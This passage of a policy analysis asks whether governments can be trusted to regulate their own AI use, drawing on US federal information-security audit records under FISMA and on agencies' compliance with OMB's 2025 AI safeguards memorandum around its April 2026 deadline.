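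Koppell raised a good objection to Wilson and Rachal: all their examples were public bodies. Without comparable private firms, their evidence might show only that regulation is difficult everywhere. Regulators of private industry also have conflicting goals, as when the US aviation regulator had both to promote airlines and to keep them safe. Koppell coded published case studies of regulation to compare the two sectors and found no dramatic differences, although public bodies stood out in their culture and in how much the courts were involved. He used only a few cases and called the work preliminary. Volokh (2012), a law professor, argues that how far the public and private sectors differ is an empirical question, so we can't settle it in advance by pointing to government's lack of a profit motive.

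Konisky and Teodoro have since made the missing large-scale comparison, using pollution and drinking water rules, and their results appear below with the evidence on compliance and penalties. In any case, the premise applies to only part of government AI, because contractors helped build most of the deployed federal systems whose origins agencies disclosed, and a contractor has the same profit motive whether it works for a ministry or a bank.

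### What safeguards cost civilian services

The best case that safeguards are too burdensome came from people who wanted government to use AI well. OMB's 2023 draft of its AI rules would have required minimum safeguards for AI in any programme that provides government benefits or services. Stanford RegLab (2023), a Stanford University group that helps agencies use data science, warned OMB in a letter that this could burden agencies with red tape. The signatories, writing as individuals, included the law professor Daniel Ho, Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

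They cited the US Postal Service, which has used machines to read the digits on envelopes since the 1960s. If the draft gave everyone a right to opt out of AI, the Postal Service would in theory have to let people opt out of digit recognition. More realistically, an agency might have to consult the public before using software to scan paper forms or search a claimant's file.

Delaying such tools can harm people. According to the letter, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic but fewer than 60% when applications surged, so people who had just lost their jobs had to wait for money they were owed. The signatories also argued that agencies should compare AI with the existing process rather than with perfection, and noted that human decisions on food assistance had an error rate of 44%. That figure comes from an official measure of decisions to refuse, suspend or end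 benefits, which counts procedural faults, such as an unclear notice, as well as wrong outcomes. Even so, if a tool makes fewer mistakes than the current process, people don't benefit from it until it is approved.

British opponents of the Clement-Jones bill made a similar case. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who had held Jones's post before her, called it "unrealistic" to require impact assessments before a purchase and said the bill would create an "administrative burden", Computer Weekly reported. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs a panel advising the government on digital services, had more sympathy for the bill than for the civil servants who opposed it. But she said she understood that Canada had found its rules on government algorithms "very heavy and difficult" to implement, though she gave no figures.

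Data on costs is scarce, so the best available evidence is what officials say delayed their projects. When GAO interviewed officials at five US departments and agencies, all five named a shortage of experts and slow purchasing. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that contracts under the standard purchasing rules can take two years to award. A one-month safety test would lengthen such a purchase by about 4%, or not at all if officials ran it while they waited. Brookings identified another source of delay in the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to reduce the number of forms the public has to fill in. Agencies may need six to nine months to get a survey approved under the law, which makes it harder to learn from users whether an AI tool works.

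Safety obligations account for some of the delay. Respondents to a White House consultation complained that security authorisation suits software that rarely changes, because a major update can trigger a new assessment. Officials at all five agencies also told GAO that they struggled to work out how to test AI. But much of the delay comes from hiring and purchasing, and would remain even if every AI safeguard were removed.

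Safeguards can also improve government services. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, pointed out in comments to OMB that testing had revealed ways to reduce racial disparities in how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks tax returns for audit. The underlying research, published earlier that year, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Ho co-authored that research, and his signing the Stanford letter is consistent with it, because the letter praised OMB's requirement to test AI in real conditions. The signatories objected to applying the same procedures to a document scanner as to a system that decides who gets benefits.

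OMB's current rules largely meet that objection because they reserve the main safeguards for high-impact AI, which excludes most scanning and search tools. A bank that scans loan applications needs no more supervision than an agency that scans benefit claims, so the objection supports matching duties to risk in both sectors.

The cost to government may also be smaller than it looks, because vendors can share it. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that most government departments buy their AI systems rather than build them, and argued that the rules for these purchases should match the proposed law for companies (openparliament.ca). If a vendor already has to test a product for private customers, a government buyer can reuse much of that evidence. The buyer would still need to test the product on its own records, since a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in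 another.

Delays caused by safety testing do more harm in government than in business. A customer whose bank is slow to modernise can switch banks, but a person waiting for a disability payment has nowhere else to go. This is a good reason to fund testing properly and approve low-risk tools quickly, but a weak reason to skip testing for systems that decide claims, because that person can't go elsewhere after a wrong decision either.

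### Constitutional limits

The last premise combines three legal doctrines, and each of them restricts less than people often assume.

Sovereign immunity protects a government from lawsuits it has not agreed to, but a legislature can still place duties on its own agencies and allow people to sue when an agency breaks them. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), a man said that a federal lending agency had reported his loan as overdue after he had repaid it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could sue the agency under the same credit reporting law that covers private lenders, because Congress had written the law to include government. Congress could also write an AI law that allows lawsuits against government agencies.

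Federal supremacy means that valid federal law overrides state law, and states cannot regulate the federal government's operations without permission from Congress. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities obtain state air pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly authorized this. The next year, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require federal facilities to comply. The doctrine is an obstacle for a state that wants to regulate a federal agency's AI, but Congress can remove it with an ordinary law.

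Congress can't order a state to pass a law or run a federal programme, but it can generally regulate an activity that both states and private firms carry out, as long as it treats them alike. The Supreme Court upheld a federal law on drivers' personal data on this basis in 2000. The law bound both the state offices that issue driving licences and the private companies that resell the data. A federal AI law that covered state agencies and companies equally would therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one aimed only at the states, so on this point the constitutional argument favours equal obligations.

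Congress can write rules for executive agencies, which already follow its laws on information security and privacy, but the separation of powers makes such rules hard to enforce. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the head of GAO executive power because Congress can remove him from office, which is one reason GAO issues recommendations rather than orders. Wilson and Rachal noted that most constitutional scholars of their time thought the courts could not settle disputes between federal agencies. The Justice Department has argued since the 1980s that the Environmental Protection Agency may not sue other federal agencies because they all answer to the president. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies, which makes it harder to set up an independent AI regulator within the executive branch.

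A government AI law in the United States would therefore have to rely largely on inspectors general, reports to Congress and lawsuits by the people harmed. These limits on who can enforce a duty don't justify leaving the duty out. They are also largely specific to the United States, since the European Data Protection Supervisor can issue orders to EU institutions and fine them.

### Standards that governments set for themselves

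If outside enforcement is this awkward, a government might do better to regulate itself. Jones told the Lords that her government had deliberately made the algorithm register compulsory through policy rather than legislation, so that it could test and revise the standard. Lane-Fox was more critical, saying that civil servants were "not keen on regulation when they feel that mandating is quite sufficient".

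Agencies often have good reasons to bind themselves. In *Agency Self-Regulation*, Magill (2009) studied limits that agencies place on their own choices without being required to by law or presidential order. An agency may want to control its junior staff, win the trust of people who deal with it or protect its policies from the next administration. Magill also shows that a self-imposed rule can have legal force. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 deportation case, the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate a decision that his own regulations had left to a separate board. Courts have since made agencies follow many of their own rules. If an agency wrote AI testing into its regulations, a person harmed by an untested system might be able to enforce that requirement in court.

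OMB's AI memorandum comes from the White House, so an agency that follows it is obeying an order rather than regulating itself in Magill's sense. Magill notes that courts generally do not enforce executive orders, and the memorandum gives the public no rights. A person harmed because an agency ignored it would therefore probably have to find another law to sue under.

The memorandum's history still offers some reason for confidence. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the Biden administration's 2024 version with the Trump administration's 2025 replacement. The replacement gave less weight to bias and removed election systems and many education uses from the list of uses that OMB presumes to be risky. But it kept the minimum safeguards and the instruction to stop using AI that does not meet them. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum while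 working at the White House, so she is not a neutral judge of how well it has lasted, but anyone can check the comparison against the two texts. The safeguards also have some support in statute. The ACLU (2025) pointed out, in a coalition letter urging the new administration to keep them, that Congress had required agencies to list their AI uses and OMB to issue guidance on discrimination.

Agreement between two opposed administrations on a rule is good evidence that officials find it workable, but much weaker evidence that agencies follow it, especially because agencies can waive the safeguards. Upturn had warned that this waiver power could undercut the safeguards.

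Wilson and Rachal doubted government's ability to regulate itself. They concluded, in a passage that Konisky and Teodoro quote, that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They suggested that people who want more regulation might prefer to leave day-to-day operations in private hands, where rules are easier to enforce. They did not conclude that public bodies should have lighter duties.

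The premise that agencies follow their own standards can be tested against decades of audits, especially audits of information security. Two other claims need separate examination. The first is that penalties do not work on public bodies. Britain's Information Commissioner, John Edwards, partly accepted this in 2022, when he decided to fine them less often because the cost falls on the people who use their services. The second is that safety obligations would delay defence work, where a delay could lead to deaths and much of the evidence is secret.

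## Information security in US agencies: the FISMA audit record

Information security is the longest-running test of the premise that agencies follow their own standards. OMB's AI safeguards date only from 2024, but federal law has required US agencies to secure their computers since 2002, and auditors check their work every year.

### What the law requires

FISMA refers to both the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which largely replaced it. Each executive agency must run a programme to protect its information and systems, including systems that contractors operate for it. The protection must be proportionate to the harm a breach would cause, so a tax office must protect tax returns more closely than the opening hours on its website.

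Congress wrote this duty, but the executive branch fills in the detail. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the technical standards, OMB sets policy and oversees the agencies, and CISA develops directives on particular threats. Agencies must comply with all of these requirements, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024). National security systems have separate rules, and OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) does not apply to them.

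FISMA is therefore stronger than a purely self-imposed mandate, because only Congress can repeal it, whereas OMB can withdraw its own AI memorandum. FISMA also requires an independent check each year, in which an agency's inspector general, or an external auditor if the agency has none, must test a representative sample of the agency's systems and judge whether its security programme works.

Under the 2002 law, inspectors general mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agency had given its staff security training. The 2014 law also required them to assess whether the agency's measures were effective, so they and OMB developed a five-level scale, which auditors have used for every part of the evaluation since 2017. CIGIE, the inspectors general's own council, recounts this history in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023*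 (2024). The table applies the scale to an invented agency that has to fix flaws in its software.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | No formal policy; staff react to events | A technician installs a fix when someone complains |
| 2, defined | A written policy that staff follow inconsistently | The policy allows 30 days for a fix, but some offices ignore it |
| 3, consistently implemented | Staff follow the policy, but the agency lacks measures of how well it works | Offices install fixes on schedule, but nobody counts the flaws that remain |
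| 4, managed and measurable | The agency measures results and makes changes in response | Headquarters tracks the remaining flaws and sends help to the slowest offices |
| 5, optimized | The practice is routine everywhere, and the agency keeps updating it as threats change | Software installs most fixes automatically, and the agency shortens the deadline when attacks speed up |

OMB normally counts level 4 as effective. At level 3, staff do what the policy requires, but the agency lacks the data to tell whether the policy works. An agency can therefore follow its rules and still be rated "not effective."

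Auditors score an agency on individual measures, such as how carefully it controls administrators' accounts. There were 25 of these for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's office of inspector general (EPA OIG, 2026). Auditors combine the measures into scores for six broad functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting intrusions, responding to them, recovering and, new in fiscal 2025, governance. The inspector general then rates the whole programme effective or not effective.

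The way auditors combine the scores can change the result. Until fiscal 2022 they generally used the most common score, and since then they have used the average. CIGIE gives the example of an agency with three measures at level 2 and four at level 4. It would score 4 under the old method and about 3.1 under the new one.

### Warnings before the OPM breach

GAO put information security on its list of government-wide risks in 1997, five years before FISMA, and has kept it there since. In the 2000s, members of the House of Representatives also published yearly report cards, which gave the government a D− in 2000 and an F in 2001 and 2002. The grade then rose slowly to a C for 2007. The later grades relied heavily on counts in FISMA reports, such as the number of completed security sign-offs and trained staff. Critics complained that an agency could improve its grade by producing more documents,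 which is one reason to treat the rise with caution.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds personnel and security clearance files for much of the federal government. In the summer of 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel records of 4.2 million people and the background investigation records of 21.5 million. The background files covered people's finances, relatives and mental health. The intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. US officials linked the theft to China.

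The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had reported serious weaknesses in the agency's security management since 2007. In an audit published in November 2014, the inspector general found that 11 of the 21 systems due for a security authorisation that year had no valid authorisation, which is a senior official's recorded decision that a system is safe enough to run. None of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with an identity card as well as a password. The auditors recommended that OPM consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but the agency kept them running.

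The 2014 audit came too late to protect the background files, which the intruders had copied that July and August. They took the personnel records in December, a few weeks after the audit. The warnings from earlier years are therefore better evidence that OPM could have acted in time. In 2016 the Republican majority on the House oversight committee concluded that basic controls, which the rules already required, could have delayed or limited the theft and might have prevented it.

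OPM's 2014 decision to keep services running is relevant to AI because OMB's AI memorandum also directs agencies to stop using high-impact systems that lack the required safeguards. Complying may mean interrupting a service people depend on.

In response to the breach, the White House ordered a 30-day "sprint" on basic security, and by the end of July 2015 the share of civilian agency users with strong logins had risen from 42% to 72%. OPM improved more slowly. In fiscal 2022 its inspector general still rated it at level 2 for identifying risks, detecting intrusions and recovering from them, and found its security programme not effective.

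### Ratings since 2017

GAO found that inspectors general rated no more than eight of the 23 largest civilian agencies effective in any year from fiscal 2017 to 2022. The figures exclude the Defense Department, which classifies its results. *Cybersecurity* (2022), an earlier GAO report, put the share at 22% to 30% between 2017 and 2020. Five agencies were rated effective in 2021, and the Departments of Homeland Security, Education and Justice joined them in 2022.

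CIGIE's study seems to contradict this, reporting that about 60% of agencies had effective programmes from 2020 to 2023. The study covers around 60 small and independent agencies, such as regulatory commissions, as well as the large ones. The table combines CIGIE's count of agencies with the number of effective ratings in OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023*.

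| Fiscal year | Large agencies rated effective | Small agencies rated effective | All agencies rated effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 45 of 62 (73%) | 52 of 86 (60%) |
| 2021 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 50 of 62 (81%) | 55 of 86 (64%) |
| 2022 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 51 of 84 (61%) |
| 2023 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 51 of 84 (61%) |

The small agencies account for essentially all of the gap between GAO's figure and CIGIE's. CIGIE suggests that large agencies find it harder to apply the rules everywhere because they often consist of many separate bureaus.

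Both figures are accurate, but GAO's is more useful for judging government AI. CIGIE's percentage gives the Chemical Safety Board, with a few dozen staff, the same weight as the Department of Veterans Affairs, with more than 400,000. Veterans Affairs reported nearly half of the government's high-impact AI uses in 2025. Its inspector general rated it at level 2 on four of the five security functions in both fiscal 2021 and 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services, which reported the most AI uses of any agency, also had a "not effective" rating in both years.

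Audits of individual agencies for fiscal 2024 and 2025 had mixed results. An outside firm found the Federal Trade Commission's programme effective in 2024, according to FTC OIG (2024). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, got the same rating, but RegReport's *FDIC info-security systems ‘effective,’ but improvements recommended* (2024) said the auditors also found weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached level 4 on 30 of 37 measures that year, EPA OIG (2025) reported. Healthcare IT News' *OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective* described another poor result for Health and Human Services. The Chemical Safety Board, a small agency, also did badly, with a level 2 rating for fiscal 2025, according to EPA OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board’s Compliance* (2026).

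Two reports from autumn 2026 describe agencies that hold sensitive financial data. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration credited the IRS with improvements but still judged its security programme not effective, according to FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* (2026). FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general found the bureau had not consistently implemented FISMA's measures. The bureau's chief information officer replied that the inspector general's report lacked context and overlooked "significant improvements".

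### Scores and ratings

Inspectors general may rate a programme effective even if it falls short of level 4. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) instructs them to consider the agency's mission, resources and risks. CIGIE gives the example of a small agency with simple systems, for which a higher level might cost more than it is worth. A large intelligence agency, by contrast, might require level 5.

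This discretion can produce inconsistent ratings. In fiscal 2022 EPA scored 3 on all five functions, and its inspector general rated its programme effective. The Department of the Interior matched or beat EPA on every function, scoring 3, 4, 4, 3 and 3, but its inspector general rated its programme not effective.

EPA's case is unusual among large agencies, though. Suppose an agency counts as effective if it averages at least 3.5 across the five functions. Applied to GAO's published scores, this rule matches the inspectors general's ratings for 22 of 23 agencies in both fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2022, with EPA the only exception each year. Discretion therefore explains very little of the large agencies' poor record.

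It may explain more of the small agencies' good record. From 2020 to 2023, their average score across the five functions was about 3.2, only slightly above the large agencies' 3.1. Yet inspectors general rated them effective about two and a half times as often. Either many small agencies earned the rating with scores below level 4, or a minority with very low scores pulled down the average. CIGIE removed the agencies' names from its data and published only averages, so readers can't tell which.

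In 2022, GAO asked OMB to clarify how inspectors general should reach an overall rating and to replace the choice of "effective" or "not effective" with a more precise scale. OMB initially rejected both recommendations, saying it wanted inspectors general to have flexibility. It later accepted the first and changed its guidance for fiscal 2025. OMB's director responded to the second in December 2023, writing that the existing scale was precise enough and gave useful context about each agency. GAO replied that it objected only to the overall rating, not to the five levels. OMB had not changed that rating by August 2026.

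OMB has a reasonable point, since the function scores are there for anyone who wants more detail. But members of Congress and reporters usually see the overall rating. That rating puts the General Services Administration (GSA), which averaged 4.8 in fiscal 2022, in the same category as EPA.

Information offices at half of the 24 large agencies told GAO that FISMA's measures did not always accurately show whether a security programme was effective, and so did 10 of 23 inspectors general. One office gave the example of an agency with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data. The tenth consists of 100,000 devices that store sensitive data unencrypted. The agency can report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, although fewer than 1% of its devices do.

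Agencies' security looks much better in their own reports than in inspectors general's assessments. OMB calculates a score out of 100 from figures that agencies' information officers submit. In fiscal 2023 the average for 23 large civilian agencies was 87, and 12 of them scored 90 or more, whereas only one had scored above 90 the year before. Over the same period, the number of large agencies that inspectors general rated effective stayed at eight. The two measures differ in scope, because OMB's score tracks progress on particular priorities, such as stronger logins, while inspectors general assess the whole programme.

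#### Following the rules and achieving results

Level 3 is a fairer threshold than level 4 because the premise is only that agencies follow their own standards. In GAO's figures for fiscal 2022, 86 of the 23 agencies' 115 function scores (75%) are at level 3 or above, and none is at level 1. But only ten agencies reached level 3 on all five functions.

By this more generous measure, large agencies follow their security policies most of the time, which is better than you would expect from the headline figure of eight effective programmes. But 13 agencies applied their policies inconsistently in at least one major area, so it is hard to call them reliable as a group. Ten of the 13 were at level 2 for detecting intrusions, and a lapse there can leave an intruder unnoticed for months.

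### Ratings and breaches

Audits would matter less if agencies with good ratings suffered as many breaches as the rest. OPM had years of poor audits before its disastrous breach, but this one famous case leaves out agencies that had poor audits and no known breach.

GAO described six notable federal incidents from fiscal 2022 and 2023, which affected seven departments. One exposed the personal details of 69,708 people at the Department of Agriculture. In another, Russian-linked hackers exploited a flaw in file-transfer software on Department of Energy systems. Five of the seven departments (71%) had a "not effective" rating for fiscal 2022, compared with 65% of all 23 agencies. Using each department's rating from the year before its incident raises the figure to six of seven. These cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and large departments may both attract more attacks and find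 it harder to earn a good rating.

Two of the departments, Education and Justice, had effective ratings for fiscal 2022. The Education Department's incident happened that fiscal year, when a flaw in a loan registration website run by a vendor exposed personal data. In February 2023, attackers used ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, against a system belonging to the US Marshals Service, part of the Justice Department.

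A poorly rated agency can also do well, as the State Department did in 2023. A group based in China read government email through a weakness in Microsoft's cloud service. State's own staff noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated. The department's inspector general had rated its ability to detect intrusions at level 2 for fiscal 2022.

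Incident counts do not settle the question either. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, up 9.9% from the year before, and nearly all were minor. OMB said agencies attributed the increase mainly to better detection and changes in how they track incidents. An agency that detects more of the attacks on its network will report more of them, so a rising count can be a sign of better security.

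The ratings are best read as evidence about management. They give some indication of whether an agency knows what systems it has and whether its staff follow its policies, but they predict only weakly which agency will be breached next.

### Why programmes fall short

GAO asked the inspectors general of 24 large agencies, this time including the Defense Department, what made security programmes ineffective. Twenty-one cited problems with management accountability, such as frequent changes of leadership or a lack of oversight of whether people carried out their security duties. Nineteen cited resources, most often an inadequate technology budget. Fourteen cited staffing, and 12 cited unclear management roles. These counts include inspectors general who said a factor mattered only somewhat. Seven called accountability a significant factor, and four said the same of resources.

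More money would therefore help, but probably wouldn't be enough. Few voters will notice when a department leaves a security role unfilled, and a manager who neglects the problem may have left the job before anyone outside the department finds out.

Some agencies do well in these audits. GSA, which runs federal buildings and purchasing, reached level 5, the top level, on four functions in fiscal 2022. Officials there told GAO that their leaders had set out to reach that level and that the agency had relatively few separate parts to coordinate. GSA also prepares checklists before each audit, based on problems that auditors keep finding. Its staff may partly be learning to pass the test, but they also fix known problems before the auditors arrive. At the National Science Foundation, technology staff meet every day to discuss security.

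These examples are evidence that agencies can meet the standards. They are also the best evidence for the premise that governments can regulate themselves, though both agencies are much simpler to run than Veterans Affairs.

### Missed deadlines in 2026

In December 2024 CISA ordered civilian agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. The settings include blocking outdated login methods and requiring more than a password. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all of them. By February 2026 the number was 78. The inspector general described this as no improvement, although ten fewer agencies were out of compliance. The count does not distinguish agencies that missed one setting from agencies that ignored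 the whole directive.

Even so, more than three-quarters of agencies were still breaking a binding order eight months after the deadline. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to make agencies comply.

OMB has more leverage because federal law lets it respond through the budget when an agency manages technology poorly, for example by recommending less money for the agency's systems. This remedy is awkward because a shortage of money is often part of the problem, and it could harm the people who rely on the agency.

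GAO also examined how agencies were preparing for quantum computers, which could eventually break widely used forms of encryption. Hostile governments may already be collecting encrypted data to read later. Since 2022 OMB has told agencies to list their vulnerable systems each year, estimate the cost of replacing the encryption and test the replacements. None of 24 agencies had fully done all three, and only one had fully done any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most of the inventories left out some of the agency's most important systems. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and 12 of the agencies agreed.

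GAO published these findings in October 2026, but its audit covered February 2024 to September 2025. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, said that agencies were meant to make the inventories more detailed each year. The government has tightened its demands since the audit. A 2026 executive order requires agencies to move their most important systems to the new encryption by the end of 2030, according to GovCIO Media's *Executive Order Speeds Up Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines*. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that can't support it, which will be difficult for any agency that still doesn't know which systems those are.

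In November 2026 GAO's *Cybersecurity* reported on zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. OMB had required agencies to meet specific zero trust goals by the end of fiscal 2024. Nearly two years later, almost all of the 22 agencies GAO reviewed had plans, but only five agencies' plans covered all the selected federal guidance. Officials cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. GAO was assessing plans, so an agency with an incomplete one may still have installed good defences.

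Agencies can also fall behind because central government gives them too little help in following its rules, and weak instructions can cause as much non-compliance as unwilling managers. CISA has run a network monitoring programme since 2012, and in 2026 GAO said that some agencies had not fully implemented it because they lacked guidance.

### From security rules to AI rules

Both security and AI safeguards require an agency to know what systems it runs, put someone in charge of each, test them, and fix or stop those that fail. If agencies struggled to list systems with vulnerable encryption, it is less surprising that GAO had to ask fifteen agencies to correct or complete their lists of AI uses.

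Agencies have also been better at approving systems than at testing them. In fiscal 2022, 95% of the 6,218 systems at the large civilian agencies had a security authorisation, far better than OPM's position in 2014, but only 5% had been through an exercise in which a team imitates a real attacker. Not every system needs such an exercise, which can be expensive. But the AI equivalent of skipping it would be approving a benefits model without trying it on difficult cases.

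Agencies also share a weakness in checking the security of outside products and services. CIGIE found that this was the lowest-scoring core measure in each year from 2021 to 2023, and the only one with a government-wide average at level 2. Contractors help build much of the government's AI, so many agencies will depend on being able to check a vendor's work.

There are good reasons to expect agencies to do better with AI than they have with information security. Security staff face attackers who keep looking for new ways in, while a model that sorts claims usually has no such attackers. Security staff also look after thousands of systems, some of them decades old. OMB's main AI safeguards applied to only 445 uses in 2025, many of them recent, so agencies have fewer systems to protect and can build in the safeguards from the start.

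But agencies have weaker incentives to get AI right than to secure their own systems. A breach embarrasses the agency, disrupts its work and may expose its own employees' records. If an AI error leads an agency to wrongly deny a benefit, the claimant suffers most of the harm, and the agency may even save money. An agency that neglects security threats to itself is unlikely to take more care over AI harms that mostly affect other people.

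A security rating also does not measure whether an AI system is accurate or fair. An agency could protect a model perfectly from intruders while the model flagged thousands of honest claimants as fraudsters. Security is still an important part of AI safety, because an intruder could steal the records a model uses or alter the model itself.

The FISMA record counts against the claim that government can be excused from outside obligations because it reliably follows its own rules. FISMA has been law for more than two decades and requires yearly independent evaluations, yet most large agencies still fall short. This doesn't show that companies do better, since few of them publish comparable audits. Comparing the two sectors requires evidence from rules that bind both.

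Much of what is known about these failures comes from evaluations that Congress required. OMB's AI memorandum does not require inspectors general to evaluate agencies' AI safeguards annually, so agencies could neglect those safeguards for much longer before anyone outside noticed.

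## How US agencies follow their own AI and privacy rules

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the federal rules on agencies' own AI to December 2020, when President Trump ordered agencies to follow principles for trustworthy AI and list their AI uses every year. The same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which told OMB to write guidance for agencies. Two years later, the Advancing American AI Act made the yearly list a legal requirement, so a president can't abolish it just by revoking an order.

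The 2020 Act required OMB to issue the guidance by September 2021, but OMB did not do so until March 2024, in memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum introduced mandatory safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply them to each such system or stop using it, though OMB could grant extensions of up to a year.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered OMB to revise the memorandum. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025 and set a new deadline 365 days later, 16 months after the original one. M-25-21 kept most of the safeguards, but agencies no longer had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, or let them opt out where practicable. People can still appeal, but someone who doesn't know that AI was involved is less likely to ask whether it made a mistake.

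### Safeguards for high-impact AI

The safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including face matching by police, medical diagnosis, visa decisions and fraud detection in benefits. An official who thinks a system in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary of the explanation, but OMB sees the explanation itself only if it asks.

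High-impact AI needs seven safeguards, which the table applies to an invented model that flags benefit claims as possible fraud.

| Safeguard | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Staff try the model on realistic claims and plan for the errors they find |
| Impact assessment | Staff record the model's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights; a colleague who did not help develop it reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk |
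| Monitoring | Staff check whether the model still works, for example after a change in the benefit rules |
| Training | Investigators learn what a flag means and how to act on it |
| Human oversight | People can step in, and payments continue until someone has looked at the flag |
| Appeals | A claimant can get a prompt human review and challenge the result |
| Feedback | Claimants and investigators can report problems |

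An agency can lawfully omit some of these safeguards in two situations. A small, temporary pilot needs only the safeguards that are practicable if the chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would make people less safe overall or would seriously impede the agency's critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must recertify the waiver each year and report it to OMB within 30 days. If a high-impact system lacks a safeguard and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it.

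These requirements are serious, and some resemble the duties the EU places on companies. But agency staff carry out every step, including the independent review, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the safeguards.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their replies with their published inventories. The article described 15 agencies, three of which had identified no high-impact uses (the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration). The table shows the other 12.

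| Agency | Response to the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short; lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
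| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not needed to end any use; published an inventory without risk levels |
| EPA | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
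| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs did best, and it had by far the most to do. Its systems include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed finding could be fatal. The four uses it withdrew are some evidence that the deadline changed the department's practices as well as its paperwork.

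A completed entry is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though. Seven of the nine fields in OMB's reporting form are multiple choice, including whether the agency has tested the system and whether people can appeal, so a superficial test produces the same entry as a thorough one. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its protections for veterans in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department might be taking the same care without describing it, but the missing detail left her less confident.

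Under a strict reading of M-25-21, EPA should have stopped using its non-compliant system on 3 April or obtained a waiver. EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its AI uses and would take any necessary corrective action. NASA's unfinished review raises the same problem if its system was in operation. Both agencies at least publicly disclosed their gaps, so reporters could find them.

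The agencies that did not report are more worrying because of what they do. Justice and Homeland Security have the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs. Homeland Security's include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identities against a database. A false match could lead agents to detain the wrong person. As of April 2026, the department had not published an updated entry showing whether it had finished its safeguards. It may have finished them, but it still would have failed to report, because OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the deadline.

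### How a label removes every safeguard

Energy's two relabelled systems show how much depends on classification. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses one of them, Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents. Energy first listed Copilot as high-impact, then removed the label in the inventory it published in April.

A contractor runs Oak Ridge for the government, and M-25-21 excludes such facilities, so Energy could perhaps have argued that the memorandum did not cover the laboratory's Copilot. It listed the laboratory's systems anyway. FedScoop described Copilot as deployed, so the exemption for pilots does not apply. A general office assistant fits none of the 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so nobody at Energy had to justify the new label in writing.

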